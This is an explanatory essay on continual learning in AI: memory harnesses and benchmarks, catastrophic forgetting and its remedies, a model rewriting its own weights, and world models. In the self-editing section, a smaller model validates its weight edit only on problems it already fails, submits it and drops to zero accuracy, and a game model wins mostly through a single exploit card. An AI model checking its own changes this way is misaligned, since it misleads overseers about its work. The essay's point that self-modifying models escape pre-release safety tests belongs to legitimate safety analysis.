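In July 2026, Epoch AI published results titled *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice*. By October, however, Claude Opus 5.5 was achieving five more of the game's 21 objectives with ten playthroughs than with two in one experimental setting, while other leading models gained two or three. Epoch AI has also observed that more capable models take better notes, so at least part of the improvement in external memory comes from better models rather than better memory software.

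Practice helped only up to a point. Epoch AI also tried 18 playthroughs, but dropped them because the additional ones had little effect. A jump in score also doesn't always reflect broad learning. GPT-6 Astra did far better than earlier models largely by exploiting one card that let it bypass much of the game's strategy. This was a legitimate discovery, since the best human player had used the same card, but Epoch AI banned it because it wanted to measure more than one trick.

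### Ladders of professional work

Zhao and colleagues' exam, from October 2026, is closer to a job. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 tasks for it, each a sequence of five assignments. In one task, a chip company uses an old version of an open-source processor core. The agent first lists the differences between that version and the latest one, including the bug fixes that affect the company's chips. It then uses the list to diagnose a faulty counter, adapts the fixes to the old core, prepares a security review, and finally writes notices for customers who already own the chips.

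An agent has to pass each level to reach the next, and any level it doesn't reach counts as failed. The weights stay frozen, but the harness keeps its memories and skills through all 120 ladders. In the first trial, the agent could submit its work once per level. In the second, an agent that failed was told the general area of its mistake and could submit once more. The best of the 17 systems, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, passed 42.2% of the levels in the first trial and 47.7% in the second. With the second chance, it completed 28 of the 120 ladders, or 23.3%.

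These scores are good evidence of how much professional work an agent can finish, but weaker evidence of learning. Opus 5 passed the first level of 85.8% of ladders in the second trial, before it had any experience of those ladders. A more skilful model will pass more levels even if it learns nothing. The scoring magnifies this effect, because an agent that fails the first level loses credit for all five.

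The decline at later levels is hard to interpret too. The typical system passed the first level of 62.5% of ladders and completed 8.3% of them. Failure to use earlier lessons may explain some of this, but an agent must satisfy every item on a checklist to pass, and the average checklist grows from 18.7 items at the first level to 36.8 at the fifth. If an agent had a 99% chance of meeting each item, independently, the longer checklists alone would lower its pass rate from about 83% at the first level to 69% at the fifth.

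The second trial doesn't isolate learning either, because it adds both feedback and another attempt. Comparing harnesses doesn't isolate it either. With the same six models, the Hermes-Agent harness passed 28.2% of levels on average and OpenClaw passed 16.8%, but Hermes-Agent may manage memory better or may just handle files and tools better. Zhao and colleagues point out that isolating learning would require comparing each system with a copy whose harness is reset to its initial state before every task. Continual Learning Bench is built around this comparison, and the exam would be much more informative with it.

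### A sequence of research projects

*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, November 2026) compared copies of five agents on machine-learning research problems. One copy of each agent kept its conversation, files and code from earlier problems, and another started each problem from scratch. The agents worked through sequences of three to five related problems, such as forecasting electricity use or finding the equation behind some data. For each problem, they had 30 minutes to write code, run experiments and choose a final solution.

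The main measure was how good the agent's best solution was, on average, over the whole 30 minutes:

U = (1/B) ∫ best(t) dt, from 0 to B

Here B is the time allowed and best(t) is the highest score among the solutions found by time t. U is higher when an agent finds the same solution sooner. If B is 30 minutes and an agent finds a solution worth 80 points after six minutes and never improves on it, U is 80 × 24/30, or 64. If it finds that solution after 15 minutes, U is 40.

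All five agents did better on this measure when they kept their experience. The improvement ranged from 3.0 points for GPT-5.4 to 21.3 for Kimi K3, which produced its first working solution 9.2 minutes sooner on average. Sonnet 4.6's final result also improved by 7.6 points, but the other four agents' final results changed by less than one point, and two of them got slightly worse. The agents with memory led by an average of 24.0 points a quarter of the way through, but by only 1.2 at the deadline.

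The head start was real and would be valuable whenever time is short, but it may have come from mundane sources such as reusable code. To test whether the insights themselves helped, Qin and colleagues erased everything between problems except "insight cards", on which the agent had recorded its conclusions, the evidence for them, and when they might fail. Some agents received cards from earlier problems in the same sequence, and others from an unrelated sequence. Relevant cards gave three of the four agents a better first solution but slowed the rest of their search. The fourth showed the reverse. None of the four clearly finished with better results.

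Qin and colleagues found that a past lesson could hold an agent back. Very specific cards kept Sonnet 4.6 using a weaker type of forecasting model. The stronger agents, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, had less to gain because they already did well from scratch. Most of these comparisons rest on a single pair of runs, and a sequence of five half-hour problems is very short compared with a researcher's career. Still, the results match Continual Learning Bench's finding that keeping experience is much easier than knowing when to use it.

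### One model, two harnesses

A harness also has to carry information within a single task. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness, but 99.9% with the same weights when the harness preserved its reasoning.

Every move in a game involves a new request to the model. Before moving, a reasoning model may work out that the blue tile is a key or that the corridor on the left is a dead end. The standard harness discards this hidden reasoning and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The other harness keeps the reasoning and compacts the history when it gets too long.

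OpenAI had described the problem in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol was doing badly. The model could see its past moves and brief comments, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again at every turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI turned on retained reasoning and compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. It also produced a sixth as many output tokens, because it no longer repeated its thinking.

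Astra's two headline scores come from different reasoning settings, but this makes little difference. The scores were 62.7% and 98.6% at the maximum setting, and the gap was even larger with reasoning turned off, at 35.2% and 96.7%. There should be little hidden reasoning to preserve in that case, so better handling of the history probably accounts for much of the gap. ARC Prize changed the handling of the history and the preservation of reasoning together, so their separate effects are unknown.

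OpenAI argues that the extra settings match the way it trains its models and runs them in its products. ARC Prize replied that its official scores avoid company-specific settings to keep comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Both positions are reasonable. The higher score is a better guide to what Astra can do in practice, since few people would do well at an unfamiliar game if they forgot their thoughts after every move. But the lower score better reflects how well Astra decides what to write down, which will matter in any job too long for its context window. ARC Prize now publishes both scores.

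The effect of the harness can also be overstated. Most of Astra's improvement over Sol remains when neither model has the extra help. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* correctly attributes the last 37 points to the harness, but Astra scored far above Sol's 7.8% even with the standard one.

Both harnesses carry information only within a single game. Astra needs to remember what a blue tile did 50 moves ago, but never anything from a game it played last month. The near-perfect score therefore shows that a model with frozen weights can learn a small, self-contained world very well while the relevant history is available. It is much weaker evidence that such a model can learn as an employee does, building up useful experience over years when most of it is irrelevant on any given day.

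## Learning that changes the weights after deployment

If training stored an agent's experience in its weights, the agent could use that experience without searching for it or filling the context window with a growing record. Gradient descent works the same way after a model's release as before. Developers still freeze the weights because training on new material tends to damage what a network already knows and can eventually damage its ability to learn.

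### Losing old abilities

Suppose a network has only two weights, w₁ and w₂, and has learned task A with both set to 1. Task A depends heavily on w₁ and hardly at all on w₂. Task B needs the two weights to add up to 4. Raising either one helps equally with task B, so gradient descent raises both to 2. This solves task B but moves w₁ far from the value task A needs. Setting w₁ to 1 and w₂ to 3 would have worked for both tasks, but the loss measured only task B, so training didn't favor that solution.

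Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues demonstrated it at DeepMind with handwritten digits in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016). Each task was to recognise the same digits with their pixels shuffled in a different fixed order. The tasks were equally hard but needed different solutions. When ordinary training moved from the first task to the second, errors on the first rose steeply and kept rising as training went on.

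A model with billions of weights has far more ways to perform both old and new tasks, but gradient descent doesn't necessarily find them. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) taught 1,000 trivia facts, one after another, to a language model with 1.3 billion weights. When training could change every weight, the model's score on a separate set of general questions fell by 89%.

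### Losing the ability to learn

A network can also become worse at learning new things, which researchers call loss of plasticity. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, showed this with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They trained a network on thousands of tasks in a row. In each task, it had to tell two kinds of object apart, such as cats from houses. The tasks did not get harder on average, and each test covered only the task the network had just practised, so forgetting earlier tasks could not lower the score. The network got up to 88% right on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task it did about as well as, or worse than, a linear network, which has no hidden layers.

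In another experiment, the network learned to recognise five kinds of object, then ten, and so on up to 100, while still practising the old ones. Up to about 40 kinds, its earlier training made it more accurate than a network trained from scratch. After that it fell behind, and at 100 it was 5% less accurate. A simulated ant that learned to walk by reinforcement learning did much worse. Even on a floor that never changed, its performance improved for about three million steps and then collapsed.

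Inside these networks, many units had stopped responding or had come to duplicate each other. (A unit is one of the sums that a layer calculates and passes on.) A new network has varied units because its weights start out random, and long training gradually uses up this variety. Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps adding more. It tracks how much each unit contributes to the next layer:

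u ← 0.99 · u + 0.01 · |h| · Σ|w|

Here u is the unit's usefulness, h is its current output, and the w's are the weights on its outgoing connections. After every ordinary training step, the method does the following:

1. It updates the usefulness of every unit.
2. It sets aside units that are too new to judge, for example those with fewer than 1,000 updates.
3. It replaces a tiny fraction of the rest, starting with the least useful. At a rate of one in 100,000 per step, a layer of 512 units gets one replacement about every 200 steps.
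4. It gives the replacement random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so that the newcomer doesn't disturb the network's answers at first.

This eliminated the loss of plasticity in the test with 100 kinds of object. On the pairs of photographs, a simple penalty on large weights also worked well, and the network kept improving for at least 5,000 tasks. Loss of plasticity therefore looks like the easier of the two problems. But the networks were small, and Dohare and colleagues considered a systematic study of large language models too expensive. They also note that the loss may not appear over a small number of tasks, so it might affect a language model that learns from every conversation but not one that is updated a few times a year.

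### Protecting and rehearsing old knowledge

Most remedies for forgetting limit which weights change, or what the network trains on.

| Remedy | What changes | When |
|---|---|---|
| Penalties on change | All weights, but the important ones only slightly | During training on the new task |
| Replay | All weights | During training on old and new data together |
| Sparse memory updates | A few hundred to 10,000 slots in a memory layer | After each new fact or passage |
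| Training on the model's own outputs | All weights | After someone supplies demonstrations |
| Layers that learn while reading | A memory module or a few chosen layers | While the model processes its input |

Kirkpatrick and colleagues' method, elastic weight consolidation, uses penalties. It adds a term to the loss for the new task, B:

L = L_B + Σ (λ/2) · Fᵢ · (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²

Here θᵢ is a weight, θ*ᵢ is its value after task A, Fᵢ is an estimate of how much task A depends on that weight, and λ sets how much the old task matters compared with the new one. The penalty acts like a spring that pulls each weight back towards its old value, and the spring is stiffer for weights that matter more to task A.

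In the two-weight example, let F be 10 for w₁ and 0.1 for w₂, let λ be 1, and let the loss for task B be the squared distance of the sum from 4. Training ends with w₁ at about 1.02 and w₂ at about 2.89. The weight that task A needs barely changes, and the sum is 3.91, close to the target. If both springs had a stiffness of 5, both weights would stop at 1.44 and the sum would be only 2.89. With the shuffled digits, equal springs likewise preserved the first task but left the network too little freedom to learn the second. When the springs were matched to importance, the network could do both tasks.

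Kirkpatrick and colleagues also trained one network on sets of ten Atari games. Each game counted for at most one point, awarded for human-level play. With ordinary training, the total stayed below one because learning a new game ruined performance on the old ones. With the penalty, the network learned to play several games, helped by a module that recognised the current game and a few settings reserved for each game. A 2025 replication by Loke, Quadri and colleagues, also called *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, confirmed on simple image tasks that the penalty greatly reduces forgetting but slightly slows new learning.

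Demis Hassabis, who co-wrote the 2016 paper, was still naming continual learning as a missing ability almost a decade later. The method is harder to apply to a language model than to ten games because the "old task" is everything the model can already do. Most weights may therefore matter to something, and each new lesson adds constraints on changing them.

Replay mixes old examples in with the new ones, so that the loss measures both. It works well against forgetting, but the store of old data grows as the model learns more. Lin and colleagues add that modern models go through several rounds of training, each of which would need its own rehearsal. The most thorough form of replay is to discard the network and train a new one on all the old and new data. Dohare and colleagues say this is the most common way to add a substantial amount of new data, and that it could cost millions of dollars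 each time for a large language model.

Replay doesn't prevent loss of plasticity, though. The network that fell behind after 40 kinds of object had the old pictures in its training data all along. Retraining from random weights solves both problems, which helps explain why developers accept the expense.

### Changing only a few weights

Lin and colleagues reduced forgetting by storing new facts in their own part of the network. They replaced part of one layer with a memory of a million slots, each holding a list of trainable numbers. For each token, the model looks up only the few slots that best match its latent state. Training can then store a fact by changing the slots the model looks up for it.

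Some slots serve general purposes such as grammar, so changing every slot a fact touches still causes forgetting. The method scores each slot with a formula that search engines use to find the distinctive words in a document:

score = (share of this batch's lookups) × ln((N + 1) / (n + 1))

Here N is the number of batches in a sample of ordinary text, and n is the number of those batches that use the slot. If N is 1,000, a slot that gets 2% of the lookups but is used in every ordinary batch scores zero. A slot that gets 1% of the lookups but is used in only nine ordinary batches scores about 0.046. Training updates only the 500 highest-scoring slots.

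Training on the 1,000 trivia facts lowered the model's score on general questions by 11% with this method, compared with 89% when all the weights were trained and 71% with LoRA, a popular method that freezes the original weights and trains small additional matrices. The sparse method learned the new facts at least as well as the other two. Some of its advantage came from using a different optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into updates, but it also forgot less when all three methods used the same one.

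The original experiment used a model built with a memory layer from the start. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) added such layers to models that had already finished pretraining, and again found rapid learning with minimal forgetting. Training all the weights taught the model little and severely damaged its mathematical reasoning. These are good results for facts, but neither experiment tested a skill such as negotiating, which may not fit into a few hundred slots.

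### Training on the model's own outputs

Skills usually come as demonstrations, such as a set of refund claims completed by an expert. Ordinary fine-tuning makes the model imitate them word for word, including habits of style that have nothing to do with refunds. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) proposes a gentler method. One copy of the model, the teacher, has a demonstration in its context window. Another copy, the student, attempts the same claim without the demonstration. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's on text that the student wrote, so that the student's weights come to store what the teacher learned in context.

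The teacher is the same model as the student, given one more document, so its answers are probably close to the student's own and the corrections can be small. In one experiment, a single model learned three skills in turn while keeping the earlier ones and its unrelated abilities. *Learning without Overwriting* (2026), a mathematical analysis, finds little difference between self-distillation and ordinary fine-tuning on a single task. Any advantage should therefore show up over a sequence of tasks, and a test on a single task would miss it.

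*Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gives the model more control over its training. Given new material, the model writes its own training examples and can choose settings such as the size of each update. Gradient descent then updates the weights. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for choices that improve its later performance.

### Layers that learn while reading

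All these methods treat learning as a separate event, whereas test-time training changes some weights while the model is processing its input. *Titans* (2025) adds a memory module that stores information from the input in its own weights, which change more when the input is surprising. If a timetable lists trains at 9:00, 10:00, 11:00 and 12:17, the last entry should change them the most. Titans handled inputs of more than two million tokens and did better than transformers with the same context window.

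*Titans Revisited* (2025) rebuilt the design and confirmed that the memory makes up for some of the information lost when a model reads a text in chunks. But updating the memory while the rest of the network stayed frozen was not enough for meaningful learning. This may be because the frozen layers never learned to use what the memory stored.

*Nested Learning* (2025) extends the idea to a whole network whose parts update at different rates. Fast parts can adapt to the current conversation while slow parts keep information that stays useful for longer. The paper reports that Hope, an architecture built this way, learns continually and handles long texts better. It also describes forgetting as a natural result of compression, because a network of limited size has to discard some information to make room for more, and so a good learner has to choose well what to forget.

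Some methods that update a model's weights as it reads discard the changes before the next input. The updates serve as a compact substitute for a long context window but produce no lasting learning.

### Eight methods under one protocol

Each of these methods did well in its own paper, on tests its designers chose. In July 2026, *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* compared eight methods on the same small model, Qwen3-8B. Two rewrite the prompt. GEPA revises the instructions after reviewing failures, and ACE keeps a playbook. Two use supervised training, one ordinary and one by self-distillation. Two use reinforcement learning, one with DeepSeek's group-relative method and one with pairs of the model's own better and worse answers. The last two compress what the model reads, one into a small trained add-on and the other into temporary weight changes.

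The model went through a sequence of stages, and after each one the researchers tested it on all of them. Backward transfer measures what later stages did to earlier ones:

BWT = average over earlier stages k of (final score on k − score on k just after learning it)

If a model scores 60% on finance questions after studying finance and 45% after going on to biology, finance contributes −15 points.

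The first sequence of subjects was tool use, finance and biology. GEPA improved by almost 40% on finance, then lost nearly all of that gain while learning biology. No weights had changed, so a system can forget catastrophically just by rewriting its instructions. Only self-distillation ended the sequence at or above the untrained model's level in all three subjects.

The second sequence covered facts that changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026. Self-distillation learned few of the changes, and its score on facts that had stayed the same fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. The group-relative method adapted best among those that change the weights. However, many of the "changed facts" were only edits to formatting or the order of a list. On a cleaned version of the test, the damage to unchanged facts mostly disappeared, but self-distillation still didn't learn the new facts.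 The two reinforcement methods ended at about 0.22 on the last set of changes, compared with 0.17 for the untrained model.

In the third sequence, the model read companies' annual reports from 2015 to 2020 and predicted whether each share price would rise over the next 30 days. The group-relative method got worse, because share prices are a noisy reward and it often reinforced lucky guesses. Self-distillation reached about 62% accuracy on future years. That figure appears to be based on 50 reports from a single year, and random guessing would do at least as well about 6% of the time.

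In the final test, which was closer to office work, an agent carried out chains of actions in an email program, such as creating a label, renaming it and then applying it to a message. A larger model, with 32 billion weights, completed 32.4% of the three-step chains without a playbook and 46.5% with one. Qwen3-8B completed none before training on a stronger agent's successful attempts and 40.0% afterwards. The trained model completed only 6.7% of the ten-step chains.

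The paper concludes that no method suits every kind of change, and the results support this for small models. A learner needs to retain skills, replace outdated facts and ignore noise, and a rule that is good at one of these can be bad at another. The ranking of the methods is less certain because the weight-changing methods had only about 16 updates per stage and the model had its reasoning turned off. The test also used a version of self-distillation in which the teacher was the previous stage's model rather than a copy that could see a demonstration.

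### A model that edits itself

In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (November 2026) let a model change its weights without training. Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, received its own weights, its marked answers to practice math problems, and a programming environment that blocked gradients. It had to write any change as code, and it could run itself up to 20 times to answer problems or inspect its latent states.

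Fan and colleagues describe one session in detail. The model noticed that 80.5% of its practice answers hit the length limit, while 96% of those it finished were correct. It compared its latent states on finished and unfinished answers and tried to weaken the difference in its late layers, where the difference was largest. Tests showed that this made things worse. The model then guessed that the problem began earlier and moved to layer 8, where it averaged the states from 20 answers of each kind to get a direction, u. It reduced what two of the layer's matrices wrote along that direction by 5%:

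W ← W − 0.05 · u uᵀ W

Three tests favoured this edit, and the model submitted it. On 490 unseen problems, accuracy rose from 57.2% to 58.3%.

The larger gain came from a revised procedure that let the model compare up to four edits at once. In the best session, the model raised one setting by 0.5 in all 48 of its linear-attention layers, which use a form of attention that needs less computation. According to the model's explanation, this makes the layers' memory fade faster, so long reasoning gets stuck less often. Accuracy on the same 490 problems rose by 6.6 points, to 63.8%.

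The controls were good. The original and edited models answered every problem eight times with the same random seeds, and the researchers chose the problems and the statistical test in advance. Before submitting an edit, the model saw how it had done on practice problems that the session could not use. The gain of 6.6 points was very unlikely to be chance, but it was the best result of eight sessions. The model withdrew in five sessions, and the other two edits it submitted raised the score by 4.0 and 0.5 points. Counting the withdrawals as zero, the average gain was about 1.4 points.

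The edits from the eight sessions did not build on each other, because every session started from the original weights and each new edit replaced the previous one. Fan and colleagues emphasise that accuracy rose and never fell over the sessions, but if the best session had come first, the later edits would have lowered it.

The edit also taught the model no new mathematics. The share of answers that ran out of tokens fell from 33.6% to 26.1%, which could account for the whole gain. Only 5.6% of the original model's answers were stuck in a loop, so a higher token limit might have let many of the other unfinished answers finish. The edit does have the advantage of requiring no extra computation per answer.

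A repair experiment gives better evidence of diagnosis. The researchers copied the model and overwrote eight rows of one matrix in the copy with noise, which reduced its accuracy to zero. They told the intact model only that some values were corrupt, and it searched the copy's weights and found the damaged matrix. Its repair raised the copy's accuracy to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the original. Applying only the part of the repair that affected this matrix would have raised accuracy to 55.0%.

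Smaller models from the same family failed at both jobs. The two-billion-weight model wrote code that crashed nine times out of ten, and described itself as "a text model without actual neural network weights". The four-billion-weight model broke itself in all 17 tests before withdrawing its edits. The nine-billion-weight model added random noise to its weights and tested the result only on problems it already got wrong, so the test could not detect a loss of accuracy. It submitted the edit, and its accuracy fell from 47.5% to zero.

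Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability emerges with scale. That is plausible, but each smaller model had only one session on its own weights. The large model also withdrew its edit when it had the same token limit as the smaller models. Its successful sessions used a lower limit, which made tests quicker and allowed more of them. None of the smaller models had a session with that lower limit.

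### Whether weights need to change at all

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made the best-known case for continual learning in June 2025, in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (Patel, 2025), where he calls it "a huge bottleneck". He argues that people are useful at work largely because they pick up context, notice their own mistakes and improve with practice, so an equally clever assistant that starts afresh every morning is much less useful. Patel had probably spent over a hundred hours building small tools with language models for his podcast, and found it hard to get humanlike labour out of the models. He thinks this difficulty, more than stodgy management, explains why large companies had not used the models to transform their work.

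*Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* notes that AI companies were paying for practice environments to teach models to use web browsers and build financial models in Excel. Patel argues that this training is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that AGI is not imminent if they won't, since people don't need to rehearse every program they might one day use.

The opposing view is that long context and frequent retraining are enough. A developer could gather experience from many workplaces and train a new model every few months on both that experience and all the old data, which would prevent forgetting. Between releases, notes and a long context window would hold new information. A detail such as a passenger's dislike of early trains hardly needs to be stored in the weights. Training in advance also makes sense even if models can learn on the job, just as firms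 prefer to hire people who already know Excel.

Retraining works poorly for knowledge that is private to one firm, because the firm may not want to share it and is unlikely to pay for its own model every few months. Such a firm depends on external memory, and in Continual Learning Bench even the best system gained only about a quarter of the available improvement from its experience. However, GPT-6 Astra mastered unfamiliar games without changing its weights, so Patel was wrong if he meant that a model must practise in each new environment during training. His argument is stronger for jobs that take months to learn, but nobody has properly tested models on such jobs.

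In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Zvi Mowshowitz disputes a different part of the argument. He argues that models without this ability would still transform the economy, because people would build their work around what the models can do. That may well be true, but it doesn't show that such models would be AGI.

AGI depends on whether a system retains and uses its experience, wherever that experience is stored. Under Burnell and colleagues' approach of testing the whole system, good notes would earn full credit. The case for changing the weights therefore rests on the practical concern that notes may never capture a skill as well as practice does. The July comparison gives this concern some support, since self-distillation retained three subjects and rewritten prompts did not. But the playbook's success with email is evidence against any claim that weights must always change.

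### When the model is no longer the one that developers tested

Developers test a model for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour before they release it. While the weights stay frozen, the results still apply to the model people use, although new notes or tools can change how the system behaves. Once the weights change, the results may be out of date. If every firm's copy learns separately, there will soon be thousands of different models, and testing one won't show how the others behave.

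Developers need to test more than the skill an update was meant to improve. Lin and colleagues' model learned its trivia but lost most of its score on other questions, and a test on the trivia alone would have missed that loss. Such a test could also miss a change in how readily a model refuses harmful requests. Fan and colleagues recommend evaluating every version a model makes of itself for both safety and performance, and having a person approve it before use. Their edits are short programs that a person can read and reverse. The many small changes that gradient descent makes are much harder to read, so a developer would have to rely on saved copies of the old weights and repeated tests, and each round of testing would make it more expensive to let a model learn.

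## Learning a model of how the world behaves

Even if an agent remembers every journey it has booked, it has to judge a new one by predicting what would happen if the passenger took it. A world model is a learned model that predicts how a situation will change, especially in response to an action. Hassabis counts world models among the things AGI still needs, but researchers disagree about how to build them and whether language models already contain them.

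### From Craik's small-scale model to the present

In *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), the psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested that an animal carries a "small-scale model" of reality in its head, so that it can try out actions before risking them in the world. *World Models*, a survey by Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), traces the idea through cognitive science to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who gave a control system a separate module that learned to predict the system's next input from past inputs and actions. In 2018, David Ha and Schmidhuber revived this design with deep networks. Their agent could train entirely inside simulations that its world model generated.

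Zidan and colleagues write a world model as a probability distribution:

p(s′, o′, r | s, a)

Here s is the latent state, a is the action, s′ is the next state, o′ is the next observation, and r is the reward. In the train example, s might record that the passenger reaches York at 14:10, and a might be booking the 14:14 connection. A good model would give a high probability to an s′ in which the passenger is still on the platform at 14:15. The agent rarely observes the whole state, so it has to infer s from what it has seen so far.

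Many people use the term more loosely. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, complains that it now covers very different things. It can mean the formula above, a video generator such as OpenAI's Sora, or any knowledge of the world that researchers find inside a language model. These are not interchangeable, since a generator that turns one prompt into a convincing video of a street may be unable to predict what would change if a driver braked.

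### Predicting what the agent will see

A generative world model predicts the next observation, usually a video frame. Predicting every pixel takes a lot of computation, so many models compress the frames first. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes one such model, Dreamer 4. One network learns to compress each frame of the game Minecraft into a short list of numbers from which it can rebuild the frame. A transformer then learns to predict the next list from the earlier ones and the player's mouse and keyboard actions. The recordings covered about 2,500 hours of play, but the model needed the actions for only about 100 of those hours to learn their effects fairly well.

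Google DeepMind's Genie 3, from August 2025, turns a text prompt into a world that a user can move around in, generated at 24 frames a second. The world stays consistent for a few minutes, so if the user paints a wall, looks away and looks back, the paint is still there. In February 2026 the driverless-car company Waymo announced a simulator built on Genie 3 that produces laser-scanner readings as well as camera images.

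Generative models have the practical advantage that people can watch what they predict. If a ball in a generated video passes through a table, anyone can see the mistake.

### Predicting latent states, and how that can fail

A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) never has to rebuild the picture. An encoder, E, turns the present observation, x, and the future one, y, into latent states. A predictor, P, then tries to get from the first to the second, given the action, a:

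loss = ‖P(E(x), a) − E(y)‖²

Suppose each latent state has two numbers. If the predictor gives (4, 1) and the encoder turns the real future into (4, 3), the loss is 0² + 2² = 4.

Dreamer 4 also predicts compressed lists, but its lists must keep enough detail to rebuild the frame. A JEPA's encoder can drop whatever is hard to predict. If it turns every observation into (0, 0) and the predictor always predicts (0, 0), the loss is zero, but the latent states contain no information about the observations. Researchers call this representation collapse. In a milder form, the latent states still vary, but only along a few directions.

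For years, developers prevented collapse with a collection of tricks, such as having the encoder predict the output of a slowly changing copy of itself. The tricks worked but made training delicate. Balestriero and LeCun (2025), in *LeJEPA*, replaced them with one constraint on how the latent states spread out:

total loss = (1 − λ) · prediction loss + λ · spread penalty

The setting λ balances the two parts, and the paper recommends 0.05. To calculate the penalty, the method projects a batch of latent states onto many random directions and checks whether the values along each direction look like a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

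A simplified version shows why this works. Let the penalty along one direction be mean² + (standard deviation − 1)². An encoder that maps everything to zero has a prediction loss of 0 but a penalty of 1, so its total loss is 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.05. An encoder whose outputs have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 has no penalty, so with a prediction loss of 0.02 its total loss is 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.019. Minimizing the loss now favors the useful encoder. Balestriero and LeCun compare the whole shape of the curve, because points can have the right mean and spread and still lie in a degenerate pattern, such as two crossed lines.

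With this penalty, about 50 different small networks learned useful representations of images without the older tricks. In the largest test, on ImageNet, a simple classifier using the frozen encoder's output classified 79% of the photographs correctly.

Balestriero and LeCun also prove, under certain assumptions, that this bell-shaped spread is best when nobody knows what tasks the model will face. Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, object that training does not reach this target in practice, and argue that it shouldn't because the target conflicts with the prediction loss. Their looser constraint matched LeJEPA's accuracy on ImageNet in 4.7 times fewer passes through the data. Both sides agree that something must stop latent states from collapsing, but they disagree about the best way to spread them out.

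### The case against predicting pixels

Yann LeCun, a deep learning pioneer who founded AMI Labs to develop world models, has argued for years that predicting pixels is the wrong goal. This claim appears in the title of 雷峰网's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*, a September 2026 report of his lecture at a computer-vision conference.

Yann LeCun's argument starts from details that nobody can predict. A camera on a moving car records thousands of leaves. No model can predict where each one will be in two seconds, and a driver doesn't need to know. A generative model still has to produce the leaves, so it spends part of its capacity on them, while a JEPA can ignore them and represent the fact that the car in front is braking.

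Uncertainty also causes blurring. Suppose a ball is equally likely to roll to position −1 or position +1, and a model must make the single guess that minimizes the average squared error. The best guess is 0, where the ball will never be. In a video, the same calculation produces a grey smear between the ball's two possible positions.

Modern generative models largely avoid the blur because they learn a probability distribution and draw one outcome from it. The ball appears on the left or the right and looks sharp either way. Compression also removes some of the fine detail they would otherwise have to predict. Dreamer 4 and Genie 3 show that a model can generate pictures and still learn a good deal about how a world responds to actions.

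However, sharp videos are not always physically accurate. *Physics-IQ Verified* (2026) tested OpenAI's video generator Sora 2 on Physics-IQ, which compares generated videos with recordings of real physical events. Sora 2 scored 25.3 out of 100 with one type of prompt and 12.7 with another.

Some of the accuracy missing from a generator's first video may still be in the model. In *GEOPHYS*, Internò, Pondaven and colleagues (2026) had another generator, MAGI-1, make several candidate videos and used an automatic score to pick the most plausible. This raised MAGI-1's Physics-IQ score from 50.0% to 64.5%. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) examined the latent states of three video generators. On a hard test of physical plausibility, classifiers using these states did about as well as classifiers using the latent states of JEPA-type encoders.

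LeCun is probably right that a generative model wastes effort on detail, but the results don't support the stronger claim that predicting pixels prevents a model from learning physics. Ignoring detail can also be unsafe. A child about to step into the road is hard to predict, so an encoder that drops whatever is unpredictable could drop the child along with the leaves.

### Whether language models already contain world models

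Text is a partial record of the world. If someone in a story locks a key in a drawer and later needs it, a model that tracks where the key is will predict the next sentence better. Training might therefore produce a world model as a by-product, or it might produce many shortcuts that usually give the same answers as one.

Othello, a board game in which players trap and flip each other's discs, provides a clean test. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer on 20 million random games written as lists of moves. The training data included neither the board nor the rules, but nearly all the moves the network predicted were legal. The researchers then trained probes, small classifiers that identify what is on each square from the network's latent states. The probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time.

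A probe can find information that a network never uses, so the researchers also edited the latent state to flip a disc. The network then predicted moves that were legal on the edited board. This is strong evidence that it used an internal board to choose its moves. A 2024 forum post, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, argues that the network works out this board with many separate rules for particular patterns of squares. That would still be a model of the board, but it could fail on patterns the rules don't cover.

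Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) found failures of this kind in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. They trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York. Nearly every turn the models gave was possible, which would normally suggest that they had learned the street map. The researchers checked this in two ways:

- If two routes lead to the same junction and the taxi has the same destination, a model should accept the same continuations after both.
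- If two routes lead to different junctions, it should recognise continuations that are possible from one and not from the other.

The models often failed. The researchers reconstructed the map that best fitted a model's directions, and it included streets that do not exist, some of which ran over other streets. The errors hardly mattered on ordinary journeys but became serious when the taxi had to leave its planned route. Forcing a detour at 1% of turns cut one model's success rate from nearly 100% to about two-thirds.

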